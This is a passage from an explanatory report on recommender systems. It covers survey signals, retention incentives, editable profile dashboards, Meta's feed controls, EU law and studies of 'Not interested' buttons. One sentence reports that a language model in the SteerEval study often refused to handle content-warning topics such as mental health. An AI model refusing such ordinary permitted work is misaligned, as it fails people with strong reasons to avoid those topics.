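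Conversely, a person who opens the app every morning may answer "very likely" after almost any video. Her answer would then predict her return very well but contain little information about the video. The model's controls for past activity reduce this problem, but they work least well for people with little history. For them, "very likely" was the strongest positive predictor apart from activity on the same day.

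An experiment that changes the recommendations is a better test. Bakhshi and her co-authors trained a logistic regression to predict the answers, counting "likely" and "very likely" as positive and the two "unlikely" options as negative. They left out neutral answers, because including them made the model worse. A video with a predicted probability p then had its score changed as follows:

- above 0.76, the score rises by a fixed amount α;
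- between 0.38 and 0.76, it stays the same;
- below 0.38, it falls by β × (0.38 − p).

A video at 0.30 loses 0.08β and one at 0.10 loses 0.28β, while videos at 0.40 and 0.75 are treated the same. The cut-offs keep the model from acting on uncertain predictions. But the lower one is set to achieve only 60% precision, so about four in ten of the videos it demotes would have got a positive answer.

In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026%). That is about three extra sessions for every 10,000, and the true effect could be close to zero. The drops in reported content (1.36%) and "not interested" feedback (2.6%) were much larger. The 2025 version of the paper presented the question as a way to capture long-term satisfaction. In the version published in 2026, Bakhshi and colleagues state that next-day predictions and a two-week test don't establish longer-run value for users.

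### Training on a button

A platform can also build a training signal from a user control. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) describes how Facebook did this with its "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons. When a person presses one, Facebook changes the score of that post and similar posts for that person. Facebook also trains a model on everyone's presses to predict which button a person would choose, even if they have never pressed either.

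People press "Show More" and "Show Less" several orders of magnitude less often than they like or comment. Meta therefore first trained the model on plentiful data, such as likes and shares, and then adjusted it with the button presses. For the presses, Meta used only posts where someone had pressed a button, so that the model has to choose between "more" and "less" for every person and post. If one view in 10,000 led to "Show Less", a model that treated every other view as a negative example would learn to predict about 0.01% for nearly everything, and the ranking would barely change.

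This makes the predictions large enough to matter, but they now describe the people who press buttons. A platform that runs a survey can correct for nonresponse by weighting the answers, because it knows whom it asked. But most people see the buttons constantly and never press them, so their chance of responding is close to zero, and an answer from one of them would need a very large weight.

"Show Less" is also as ambiguous as "Not interested": someone who presses it on a cousin's post about a new convertible may want fewer posts from the cousin or fewer about cars. Meta notes that people sometimes like a post and then ask for less of the same, perhaps because they have seen enough. The survey question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" is narrower, although a low rating doesn't show whether the topic, the music or the style was wrong.

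### How the wording changes the answer

Participants in the 2024 workshop had often found that small changes in a question's wording produced different results. People answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Their answers also differ when they are asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. Training on each wording would produce a different recommender. For example, a user may enjoy a cruel joke but think it does the world no good, so a recommender trained on what she likes would show her more such jokes, and one trained on what she thinks is good for the world would show her fewer.

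The answer options matter too. On five-point scales, almost all the ratings platforms got were 4s and 5s. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so the answers barely separated decent posts from excellent ones. YouTube responded by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding", which leaves more room at the top of the scale.

Companies can also word survey questions to get the results they want. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms tried questions until they found some whose answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. This can be a sensible check that a question works, but it also lets a company pick an innocuous question and use the answers to present a more controversial decision, such as demoting certain political posts, as what users asked for. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for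 the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

### What a platform optimises when it keeps a survey

Platforms at the workshop reported that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but others weren't. The result depended on the wording of the question and how the platform defined retention. A company that tries many questions and keeps those that raise retention is using people's answers to predict retention. The ranking formula includes the survey term, but the company still uses retention to decide whether to keep that term and how much weight to give it.

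Meta's researchers openly describe making users feel that "this app knows me!" as a route to long-term retention, in their summary of the survey model for the *Wednesday Poster Session* at RecSys 2025. Retentive Relevance goes further and puts this goal in the survey question itself, by asking users how likely they are to return. A person who wishes she could stop using the app could truthfully answer that she is very likely to return.

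There is a reasonable case for selecting surveys this way. People tend to leave services that give them nothing, so retention is some evidence of value, and users can benefit whatever the company's motive. In the Retentive Relevance test, reported content fell 45 times as much as sessions rose. After its launch, TikTok's survey model reduced reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

The difficulty arises when acting on people's answers would reduce retention. Suppose a platform asked, "Do you wish you had stopped watching earlier?" and used the answers to recommend less compelling videos late at night. If sessions fell, the platform would drop the question under its usual test, however accurately people had answered it. After many rounds of such tests, most of the remaining questions would be ones on which users and the company agree, so the company could truthfully report that listening to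 users is good for business.

Short tests make this worse, because some improvements reduce use at first. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and was rising after three months. Facebook removed some of its quality measures for a random group of users and found that they were more active after a month but less active after two years. A two-week test would have favoured the wrong choice in both cases. These examples concern quality ratings rather than surveys, but using surveys to demote clickbait could easily have the same delayed benefit.

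Better answers about single items also don't guarantee that people are happier with the service. Workshop participants said that most ranking changes affect overall satisfaction too little to detect, even in large experiments. A company could also ask about the whole last session, which would let Maria say that she enjoyed every video but stayed too long.

It would then have to decide what those answers are worth. Suppose tests of four weights on a survey term give these results:

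| Weight w_s | Satisfied with the session | Sessions per user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | no change |
| 1 | 55% | +0.03% |
| 2 | 57% | −0.02% |
| 4 | 60% | −0.30% |

A company that maximises retention picks a weight of 1, while one that maximises user satisfaction without losing more than 0.1% of sessions picks 2. Managers who use the second rule must state in advance how much retention they would give up for better survey answers. Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou didn't face that trade-off in their published tests, because survey results and retention improved together.

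## Dashboards that show the profile and let people correct it

A dashboard is a page that lists the tastes the recommender attributes to Maria and lets her correct them. A survey only lets her answer the questions the company chose to ask, without showing her what the system has concluded about her. If she opens her dashboard and finds "air accidents" between "restored aircraft" and "museums", she can see why her feed is full of crash reports and object to the whole topic at once instead of rejecting posts one by one.

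### What to show and what to let people change

The simplest dashboard is a list of topics. A more detailed one adds the evidence for each topic, such as "you watched seven crash videos on 3 March", which would remind Maria that she was nervous about a flight that week. The platform can also label each post with the topic that led to it being recommended, so that when Maria dislikes a post, she can find the line in her profile that needs correcting.

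Deleting a topic and asking for less of it are different corrections. If Maria deletes "air accidents", the system should behave as if it had no evidence about whether she likes the topic. If she asks for less of it, she is saying she dislikes it, so the system should rank accident posts below posts on topics she has never mentioned. A reset clears the whole profile, including correct entries such as "restored aircraft".

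The system can also undo a deletion. If it rewrites her profile every week from her full history, "air accidents" will come back because the seven crash videos are still in that history. To prevent this, the system has to drop those seven records or store her deletion as an instruction for later summaries.

Maria also needs to see what an edit does. If crash reports keep appearing for a day after she deletes "air accidents", she can't tell whether the system failed to apply her edit or is still showing posts it had already picked. A preview of her next ten posts with and without the edit would help, especially if the deletion also removed posts about aircraft design.

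Researchers tested controls like these long before language models could write profiles. In *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations* (2015), Harper, Xu and colleagues let people on MovieLens adjust how popular and how recent their recommended films should be. People rated the resulting lists more highly, and they chose different settings, so no single default would have suited everyone. In the same year, Parra and Brusilovsky had 40 people try SetFusion, which had sliders for weighting several recommendation methods and a Venn diagram showing which methods had picked each item. How readily people accepted its recommendations depended partly on how trusting they were in general.

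*Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that describes a reader by a short list of concepts from documents she has read and lets her edit that list. Participants improved their recommendations by making such edits. *SteerEval* points out that studies of these interfaces often measure satisfaction or ease of use. But people can enjoy moving a slider that has very little effect, so researchers also need to check whether the recommendations change as the user intended.

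### A description of the model or its input

Two dashboards can look the same to Maria and work quite differently. In one, the recommender ranks posts with an embedding z that it learned from her clicks, and a separate program describes z in words:

text = describe(z), score(i) = f(z, i)

Here the text is only an output, so her recommendations don't change if the program writes "enjoys cricket" by mistake. Correcting the text doesn't change them either, unless engineers have built another way for her edit to affect the ranking, such as a filter or a score boost.

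In the other, the recommender ranks posts from the text itself:

text = summarise(history), score(i) = f(text, i)

A mistake in the summary now leads to bad recommendations, but correcting the summary also changes what the system recommends. The recommender can't use anything the summary leaves out, such as a taste that shows in Maria's clicks but is hard to put into words.

Some systems combine the two by averaging a vector from the text with a vector from behaviour:

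z = α · z_text + (1 − α) · z_history

Suppose her interest in accidents is 0.8 in both vectors, and her edit lowers the text's value to 0. With α = 0.5, the combined value is still 0.4. The behavioural vector keeps the recommendations accurate, but it also preserves half of the interest she tried to remove.

### From a history to an editable text

Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, built an editable-profile system called CCBR for clothes, films and songs. It works in four steps:

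1. A multimodal language model, which can process images, sound or video, describes each item in words. For films, it uses the trailer. It doesn't receive the title, so it can't rely on what it memorised about the film during training.
2. A language model merges the descriptions of everything in the user's history into one profile.
3. A text encoder turns the profile into a vector.
4. Part of an ordinary recommender, originally trained on who chose what, turns that vector into a score for every item in the catalogue.

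The text encoder has to learn to turn profiles into vectors the recommender can use. It first learns to predict from a user's profile the mix of genres or tags in their history. The recommender already has a vector for each user in the training data, so the encoder then learns to place each profile close to that user's vector and far from other users' vectors.

If someone deletes "disaster films" from her profile, the system repeats the last two steps, encoding and scoring, with the new text. Encoding takes about 20 milliseconds and scoring takes less than one. Writing a new summary takes 10 to 13 seconds, which is too slow for every visit but acceptable when a profile changes.

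People can also edit their profile by giving an example. A user might upload a favourite song that is new to the system, which then describes the song and revises the profile. Öncel and colleagues simulated this by adding items they had kept out of training, and the recommendations shifted about as much as when a language model edited the profile's text.

### The price in accuracy

Ranking from a paragraph of text loses some detail. Öncel and colleagues tested CCBR on users who weren't in the training data, trying seven ordinary recommenders as the final step. The table uses the most accurate of the seven for each catalogue. Scores are NDCG@100, which covers the top 100 items.

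| Catalogue | Items | From behaviour | From the text profile | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 11,355 | 0.515 | 0.496 | 4% |
| Clothes | 1,943 | 0.270 | 0.222 | 18% |
| Songs | 31,046 | 0.462 | 0.323 | 30% |

The paper concludes that CCBR "does not significantly deteriorate" recommendations, which is fair for films but hard to accept for songs. Thousands of songs might match a phrase like "mellow acoustic ballads", while a listening history can narrow them down to the few that similar listeners chose. But part of the loss comes from the encoder. Replacing it with a small language model cut the loss to 8% for clothes and 17% for songs.

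CCBR was more accurate than TEARS, an earlier system with editable profiles, which scored 0.484 on films with the same recommender. Öncel and colleagues ran a merged version of TEARS with α = 0.5.

A recommender that works from a written profile can be almost as accurate as a standard one, but this doesn't prove that it uses the profile to match items to the person. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, repeated a 2024 experiment by Ramos and colleagues, whose system summarises a person's reviews, then uses the summary and an item's title to predict the person's rating. The reproduction scored 0.945 on NDCG@10 for Amazon films and 0.961 for TripAdvisor, compared with 0.948 and 0.964 for a standard recommender that uses no text. But the test only asked the system to order items that the person had already chosen to review, and a model can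 do that well by favouring items that most people rate highly.

### When an edit changes the text and nothing else

Mamie and van den Bergh therefore took the profile of a fan of romantic comedies, rewrote it to make crime the favourite genre, and compared the predicted ratings of 330 romance, action and crime films before and after. The edit raised the predicted ratings of all three genres by similar amounts. The average rose from 4.00 to 4.09 stars for crime films and from 4.10 to 4.16 for romances, so romances were still rated higher on average even though crime was now the favourite genre in the profile. The number of crime films in the top 50 rose from 14 to 15.

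A predicted rating can be split into parts:

rating(u, i) = average + a(u) + b(i) + c(u, i)

Here a(u) is how generously user u rates items in general, b(i) is how much people like item i, and c(u, i) is how well this item suits this person. Only c(u, i) can make two people's lists differ, because changing a(u) adds the same amount to every item's predicted rating and doesn't change the order. In a test with 25 real profiles and 24 items, c(u, i) accounted for 4% of the variation in predicted ratings when the model had only titles, and 16% when it also had descriptions. The profile accounted for almost half of the variation, but nearly all of that came through a(u). Mamie and van den Bergh write that users could control "how generously they are modeled".

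They also altered the model's internal numbers, pushing them from "romance" towards "crime". This raised a simple classifier's estimate, based on those numbers, that the user preferred crime from 6% to 100%, but the crime films moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330. The edit changed how the model represented the user's taste but barely changed how it ranked the films.

The researchers blame the training task, which used only items that people had chosen and reviewed. The training data therefore contained no mismatches, such as a horror film offered to someone who avoids horror, and the model could reduce its error by learning who rates generously and which items are popular. When tested on picking out an item a user had reviewed from among 99 others, it did little better than chance, while a recommender trained to rank chosen items above unchosen ones did well. The researchers recommend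 training the profile system to rank items in the same way. CCBR's training does include mismatches, because each profile has to match its own user better than other users, and this may be why edits to its profiles do change the list.

### How far an edit moves the right items

*SteerEval* tested edits on a wider range of topics: 19 film genres and 75 content warnings from Does the Dog Die, a website where volunteers record whether a film contains things such as drownings or dying pets. For each topic and each of ten users, the researchers took 50 films tagged with the topic and 50 without the tag, and had a language model score all 100 against the user's profile. They then added one sentence to the profile, asking for more or less of the topic, and had the model score the films again.

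The measure is AUC, which here is the share of tagged-untagged film pairs in which the tagged film ranks higher. Asking for more of a topic in the profile raised AUC by 0.0476 on average, and asking for less lowered it by 0.0266. With 50 untagged films, the average tagged film overtook 2.4 of them in the first case and fell behind 1.3 in the second. AUC moved in the requested direction for 89 of 94 topics when the request was for more, but for only 76 when it was for less.

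The average hides a large gap between genres and content warnings. The table shows the measure as the number of untagged films that the average tagged film passed.

| Topics | "More": places gained | "Less": places lost |
|---|---|---|
| Genres | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Content warnings | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Content warnings, with the answer added to each film's description | 6.1 | 8.6 |

Asking for less of "the dog dies" lowered the average film by only about a twentieth of a place, so it would barely have protected a person trying to avoid such films. The main problem was missing information, as the last row shows. The model had only a title and a short description, which seldom reveals whether a dog dies, and it followed instructions much better when someone had already looked up the answer. The test used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A newer model would probably have more information about well-known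 films, but it would have the same difficulty with a video uploaded an hour ago.

Rewriting the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence, possibly because it removed statements that contradicted the request. It would also take more effort, unless a language model did the rewriting. But the model sometimes refused, apparently because its safety training led it to treat the topic as harmful. The researchers set aside 53 of the 128 content warnings because the model often refused or misread them. Some of these concerned prejudice, graphic imagery and mental health, which some people have strong reasons to avoid.

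Steering did little damage to the rest of the ranking. The film each user actually watched next mostly kept its place among films with the same tag status, although it fell 3.4 places when the request was for more of a topic it belonged to. However, the ranking had little accuracy to lose, since the film started at about 20th out of 50 and random order would have put it at 25.5 on average.

### Why "less" is harder than "more"

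*SteerEval* also tested a faster ranker that compares the embedding of the profile with the embedding of each film. When the profile contained a request for less of a topic, this ranker moved the topic up nearly as much as when it contained a request for more. This is probably because an embedding mostly reflects what a text is about. In an invented example, "likes restored aircraft" might have the vector (1, 0), where the second number stands for accidents. A biplane post at (1, 0) scores 1, and a crash report at (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.7. If Maria adds "does not want accidents", the profile now mentions accidents, so its vector might move to (0.7, 0.7). The biplane post drops to 0.7 and the crash report rises to 0.98.

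Öncel and colleagues had the same trouble with dislikes. CCBR's usual profiles contain only what people like. Removing a genre from these profiles clearly reduced the number of films from that genre, but changing "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror" didn't reliably lower the share of horror films. The researchers then trained another version on profiles that described films with four or five stars as likes and films with one or two stars as dislikes. With this version, "dislikes" consistently lowered the genre's share.

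This required ratings, and most platforms have few explicit dislikes. Without such training data, a dashboard can handle a request for "less" by deleting text from the profile and adding a separate filter, instead of writing the dislike into text that the model may process incorrectly.

Edits could also have little effect when a topic was common or rare. Half of the films in the catalogue count as drama, so removing drama from a profile still leaves many dramas that suit the user for other reasons. With clothes, edits worked well for common products such as socks but had almost no effect on rare ones such as slippers. People will probably edit less neatly than the language model that made all of these edits, which changed one topic at a time. Two other models judged that over 98% of its edits to clothing profiles left the rest of the profile intact.

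### The tools Meta has released

Meta has put topic controls into three of its apps.

| Tool | Introduced | What people can do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Your Algorithm | December 2025 | See topics, add topics, ask for more or less | Until the user changes it |
| Threads, Dear Algo | February 2026 | Ask for more or less in a public post | Three days |
| Threads, Your Algo | June 2026 | Ask for more or less in private | One day to one week |
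| Facebook, Your algorithm | October 2026 | Add and manage topics, give feedback in their own words | No limit announced |

Instagram's tool is the closest to a full dashboard. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), it began with Reels, the app's short videos, and Instagram extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. The tool opens with an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence the user's recommendations. One set of preferences applies across the app. Posts that come from a chosen interest carry a label such as "From Running", which the user can tap to change that interest.

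The summary on Maria's dashboard appears to describe the recommender more than it controls it. Instagram acts on an added interest through the three components that Guo and colleagues tested, but the rest of the ranking still draws on behaviour.

Dear Algo lets Threads users request changes to their feed but gives them no profile to correct. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), a user writes "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of, and can repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed. The feature started in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Each request lasts three days, which Social Media Today points out gives people time to see how the change affects their feed. Your Algo, which lets users make the same kind of request privately, dates to 16 June according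 to ChatAI's *Social Platforms Turn to AI-Powered Feed Customization* (2026). In an example from The Indian Express, a user asks for more sport and less stressful news.

These requests can affect the feed even after their time limit. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said that engaging with the requested posts "should teach the main algo" to keep showing such content. If Maria asks for news about one crash for three days and reads a lot of it, her feed may still be full of crashes in the fourth week. Hayes also said that requested posts would carry an explanation, which would at least help her see where the change began.

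Meta announced Facebook's version on 13 October 2026 but did not say when it would launch or in which countries and languages, according to Kurir's *Facebook menja algoritam*. After people tap "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked, and they can answer in their own words. Meta promises that recommendations will adapt within the same session. Kumari (2026) writes in *Tired of AI slop?* that Facebook's ranking systems still decide what people see.

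### One input or an illusion

Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product, told Fast Company that Your Algorithm is "one input we have into your Reels experience". She said people who add interests will still see other content, because they also use Reels to discover interests they don't know they have. When she added kittens to her topics after adopting a cat, she said, her feed changed immediately, though the change might previously have taken days.

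Social Media Today wrote that the same tool seemed to be more about "the illusion of control". It argued that Meta earns more when the system decides what people see, so the company will keep any control too weak or too hidden to reduce the time they spend in the app. The article was responding to tests that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had described. These would make the panel easier to reach, for example by pulling down the home screen, but easier access doesn't increase an edit's effect on recommendations.

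Guo and colleagues' randomised test is evidence against the claim that the control does nothing, since adding an interest brought matching videos much less often without those components. But Meta ran the experiment, and it tested adding interests, not removing them. It's easy to add a few kitten videos to a feed of hundreds a week. Removing a topic that holds people's attention would test the company's intentions better, because viewing time might fall.

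The critics may also be wrong to assume that control and engagement conflict. Vicente (2026), in *Why do our algorithms want to talk to us?*, expects a finely tuned feed to draw people in further, although others hoped it would reduce compulsive scrolling. If she is right, Meta has a commercial reason to make topic edits work well. It would have less reason to offer an edit such as "stop after twenty minutes", and *SteerEval* also does not test requests about the amount of viewing.

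### What European law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, but it doesn't require a dashboard. Platforms must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options people have to change the parameters. If there are several options, platforms must let people switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the app that shows the ranked items.

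Article 38 adds a duty for very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed or a list of what is popular nearby. The European Commission can fine a company that breaches the Act up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The disclosure duty concerns how the system works in general, so a platform can state that it considers "topics you have shown interest in" without telling Maria that "air accidents" is one of hers. The no-profiling option doesn't correct her profile either. If she chooses it to avoid the crash reports, she also loses the restored aircraft.

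The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the feed based on profiling after they had chosen another one. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the alternative easy to find and to remember people's choice. The order applies to users in the Netherlands.

The Commission has relied more on the Act's separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. In January 2026 it extended its investigation of X to cover the recommender system, including the switch to ranking based on Grok. In February it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design is addictive and breaches the Act. It named the highly personalised recommender as one of the causes, along with infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. TikTok can respond before the Commission decides.

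### What a readable profile gives away

Making a profile easier for Maria to understand also makes it easier to understand for a partner, an employer or a thief who picks up her phone. They would learn little from an embedding of a thousand numbers, but a line of text could reveal that she is having fertility treatment or looking for a job.

Corrections can reveal more about a person than behaviour does. Many people watch a video about eating disorders out of curiosity, but someone who asks never to see one has probably told the platform something about their health. A written request is also much less ambiguous than a quick swipe past a video. Several of the content warnings in *SteerEval* cover similarly sensitive topics, including miscarriage and suicidal statements.

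Dear Algo made this worse by requiring a public post. The News International's *Threads launches Dear Algo AI feature to personalise feeds in real time* (2026) noted that this puts off people who want to keep their preferences private. Your Algo hides the request from other users, but Meta still receives it. Fast Company expects the interests stated on Instagram to improve ad targeting too, so correcting her feed could also make Maria more valuable to advertisers. A platform could prevent this by using dashboard edits only for recommendations and deleting them when they expire.

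If a platform leaves sensitive topics off the dashboard but the model still uses them, Maria sees an incomplete profile and can't correct the inferences that might upset her most. A safer design would use those topics for recommendations only if she adds them herself, and would ask for a passcode before showing the page.

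## Whether people use the controls, and whether the controls work

Most people don't use tools like Maria's dashboard. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop put usage of their controls at a few percent at most, apart from following accounts, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Twitter in which between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. Meta doesn't appear to have published how many people use Your Algorithm on Instagram or the two request tools on Threads, so outsiders can't tell whether more people use these newest controls.

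Low use doesn't necessarily mean that people are happy with what they get, as Meta's figures on a different setting suggest. When the company let people hide the like counts on posts, 0.72% did so. When it hid the counts by default and let people bring them back, 35% left them hidden. (The figures come from a 2021 internal document that Massachusetts quoted in a lawsuit against Meta.) The default changed the result almost fiftyfold, so neither number measures how many people want hidden counts.

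The second figure also shows that inertia isn't the whole explanation. If 35% left the counts hidden, 65% turned them back on, perhaps after a prompt from the app. People notice when like counts disappear. Maria can't notice a similar loss, because she has never seen the feed she would get without the crash reports.

### Why so few people press the button

Many people don't know about some of YouTube's controls for recommendations. For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) surveyed 300 US adults and adjusted the answers for age and gender. About 44% didn't know that YouTube has a "Not interested" button, and 65% didn't know about "Don't recommend channel". Nearly everyone knew about "Dislike".

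Among people who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to get rid of them. This is compatible with the workshop's figure of a few percent, because the survey counted anyone who had ever used the button, even once two years ago. It suggests that many annoyed users would try a control if they knew where to find it.

The button for rejecting a video takes some exploring to find. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that TikTok users have to open the Share menu or hold a finger on the video, and that few would think to look under Share for a way to reject it. YouTube puts its buttons behind a three-dot menu.

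Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested a one-click way to reject YouTube videos in a 2022 experiment described in its *Meager and inadequate*. Volunteers installed a browser extension that gave some of them a "Stop Recommending" button on every video. Those who saw the button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own controls. The difference was not statistically significant, because a few very active people made it too uncertain. When everyone who gave more than 50 pieces of feedback was excluded, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. Excluding people after seeing the data can distort a comparison, but here it would more likely hide an effect than create one, because a convenient button pushes some people over the limit and they are then excluded.

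People who saw the button watched no fewer videos than those who didn't. But both groups had volunteered for a project about recommendations that people regret, so they probably complained far more than ordinary users. Platforms at the workshop had tried introducing controls when people sign up, prompting them at certain points in a session, and showing the control on every item. One platform had shown that this can increase use up to tenfold, but if only 1% of people used the control at first, most still wouldn't use it after that increase.

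Even people who know about a control may find it too much work. Meta's internal surveys found that young users rarely change their settings, and some called trying to change their notifications "overwhelming". Item-level buttons are simpler, but a person who wants less of a topic has to reject one video after another and hope the system infers what the videos have in common.

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, review research on feed settings and conclude that people seldom discover separate settings pages, and that those who do set preferences there gradually stop going back. Fast feeds of short videos make this worse because the next video starts before the viewer has worked out what was wrong with the last one.

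People often can't tell whether a control has done anything, because everything else they do also affects which posts they see later. Liu and colleagues cite a usability review of YouTube which found that people avoided some controls because they couldn't predict the effects and thought some were irreversible.

Explanations might help, but platforms have little evidence that they keep people coming back, partly because few have tested this. One company at the workshop found that notes like "person X also clicked Y" increased retention, engagement and the exploration of new content, which it attributed to the mention of another person. A note such as "we show you fewer crash reports because you rejected three" lacks that social appeal. A company that judges features by retention has therefore had no strong commercial reason to show people what their feedback did.

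### What a few presses can still do

Like survey answers, button presses can improve everyone's feed even when they are rare. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. It still trained a model on light negative feedback, such as pressing the X in the corner of a post, and used the model's predictions in ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that scores on the "worth your time" survey rose by 3.3%, viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%, and more people said that posts led to useful political discussions (up 4.3%).

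Rare signals are easy to abuse, though. If only a few dozen people would normally report a post, a hundred organised opponents can outnumber them. A 2019 study of Twitter found people reporting and dismissing posts to benefit their own account or a cause. Some platforms cap the effect of such signals. Others have explored giving each user a trust score to help decide whether a complaint should demote a post immediately or send it to a human reviewer.

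These uses of the data don't depend on whether the button works for the person who presses it. Maria's press could help Facebook demote crash reports for thousands of strangers while her own feed stays much the same. To measure the effect on her own feed, researchers have to compare accounts where the button is pressed with accounts where it isn't.

### "Not interested" on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues made this comparison on TikTok with automated accounts. They first gave an account an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. The account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in its main feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. TikTok quickly adapted its recommendations to the interest. The sports betting account got 89 videos on the topic among its 200, compared with three for an account that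 skipped everything.

The researchers then copied the account's viewing history in the main feed to several new accounts, so that they could attribute later differences to how they treated each one. In a first test, two accounts kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two marked them "Not interested". Over the next 200 videos per account, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for those that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button.

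The last figure was not significantly different from what accounts with no history received. The button therefore seems to have removed the interest TikTok had inferred without blocking the topic. Cooking is popular enough that new users see it anyway, and 4.75% is still nine or ten videos in every 200. Someone trying to stop gambling might want to see no gambling videos at all.

The main experiment ran the comparison between skipping and the button five times for each of three topics. Both made the topic appear less often, and the button reduced it significantly more in ten of the fifteen runs. The accounts using the button watched each unwanted video before marking it, which normally signals interest, so on TikTok, at least, pressing the button seems to outweigh watching the video. Pressing it immediately might have a stronger effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

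After another 200 videos, half of the accounts began watching videos on the topic again, while the other half went on skipping or pressing. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the account that had resumed watching received significantly more of them than its twin.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
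| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The button gave more lasting protection than skipping, but these counts probably miss some smaller relapses because the test used a strict threshold and only 200 videos per account. If one twin account got ten betting videos, the other had to get about 25 before the difference counted.

A relapse isn't necessarily a fault in the recommender. People change their minds, and a system that ignored renewed interest in cooking would be frustrating. But someone who gave up betting videos in January and weakens in March could behave the same way, and watch time alone doesn't distinguish a lapse from a change of mind. As with an old written request, the platform could ask whether the instruction still applies, and keep following it until the person answers.

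Automated accounts are also more consistent than people. They never liked, shared or followed anything, they rejected every video they recognised as on the topic, and they didn't take up a new interest that could have replaced it. Kaplan and colleagues note that their results don't contradict users who say the button fails, since a reduction can be statistically clear and still be smaller than a person expected.

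### Why two studies of YouTube disagree

Two earlier studies of YouTube reached very different conclusions about the same buttons. Liu and colleagues ran 140 automated accounts in August 2022 on four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion, left-wing politics and right-wing politics. Each account watched 40 videos on its topic and then applied one remedy 40 times, such as deleting a video from its history. If the remedy was a button on a recommended video, the account pressed it whenever its topic appeared on the home page. The "Not interested" button worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average.

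Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports on a study of 22,722 volunteers who used a browser extension with a "Stop Recommending" button. The extension randomly assigned them to groups, and the button sent YouTube a different signal for each group, or no signal. Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, pairing a video that a person had rejected with one that YouTube recommended later. If the two were too similar, the second counted as a bad recommendation. The "Not interested" signal prevented only 11% of bad recommendations.

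The table puts both results beside the ratings that people gave in Liu and colleagues' survey, where 5 meant completely effective.

| Control | Topic removed from home page (Liu and colleagues) | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Users' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 88% | 11% | 3.4 |
| Remove from watch history | 77% | 29% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 49% | 43% | 4.1 |
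| "Dislike" | 30–45% | 12% | 2.5 |

Repetition probably explains part of the gap. The automated accounts spent the whole second phase of the experiment rejecting one topic, whereas Mozilla's volunteers could reject anything and spread their feedback over many subjects. Suppose each press removes 5% of the remaining videos on a topic. Two presses would remove about 10% of them, and 40 presses would remove 87%. (The 5% is invented, and the accounts pressed fewer than 40 times when their topic stopped appearing.)

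After the first phase, the automated accounts also stopped watching videos and so did nothing to renew the interest, except for those whose remedy was to watch neutral news. People keep using YouTube and may watch videos similar to those they rejected. The volunteers could also use YouTube's own buttons alongside Mozilla's. If people in the group whose clicks sent no signal did so, every control would look weaker by comparison. Many of the volunteers probably had years of viewing history, while each automated account had acquired its interest in a few hours.

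The controls' effect also depends on where the recommendations appear. Liu and colleagues' 88% applies only to the home page. None of their remedies had a significant effect on the sidebar beside a playing video, where YouTube seems to rely mainly on what is playing. Mozilla also found that feedback affected the home page more than the sidebar, though its overall figures combine the two.

The studies also define success differently. If Maria rejects a loud video about a plane crash and YouTube recommends a loud video about a shipwreck, Mozilla's assistants might call the two similar, while a count of aviation videos would show an improvement. Liu and colleagues labelled whole channels by topic, so they could tell whether left-wing politics had disappeared from the page, but not whether the specific thing that annoyed someone had.

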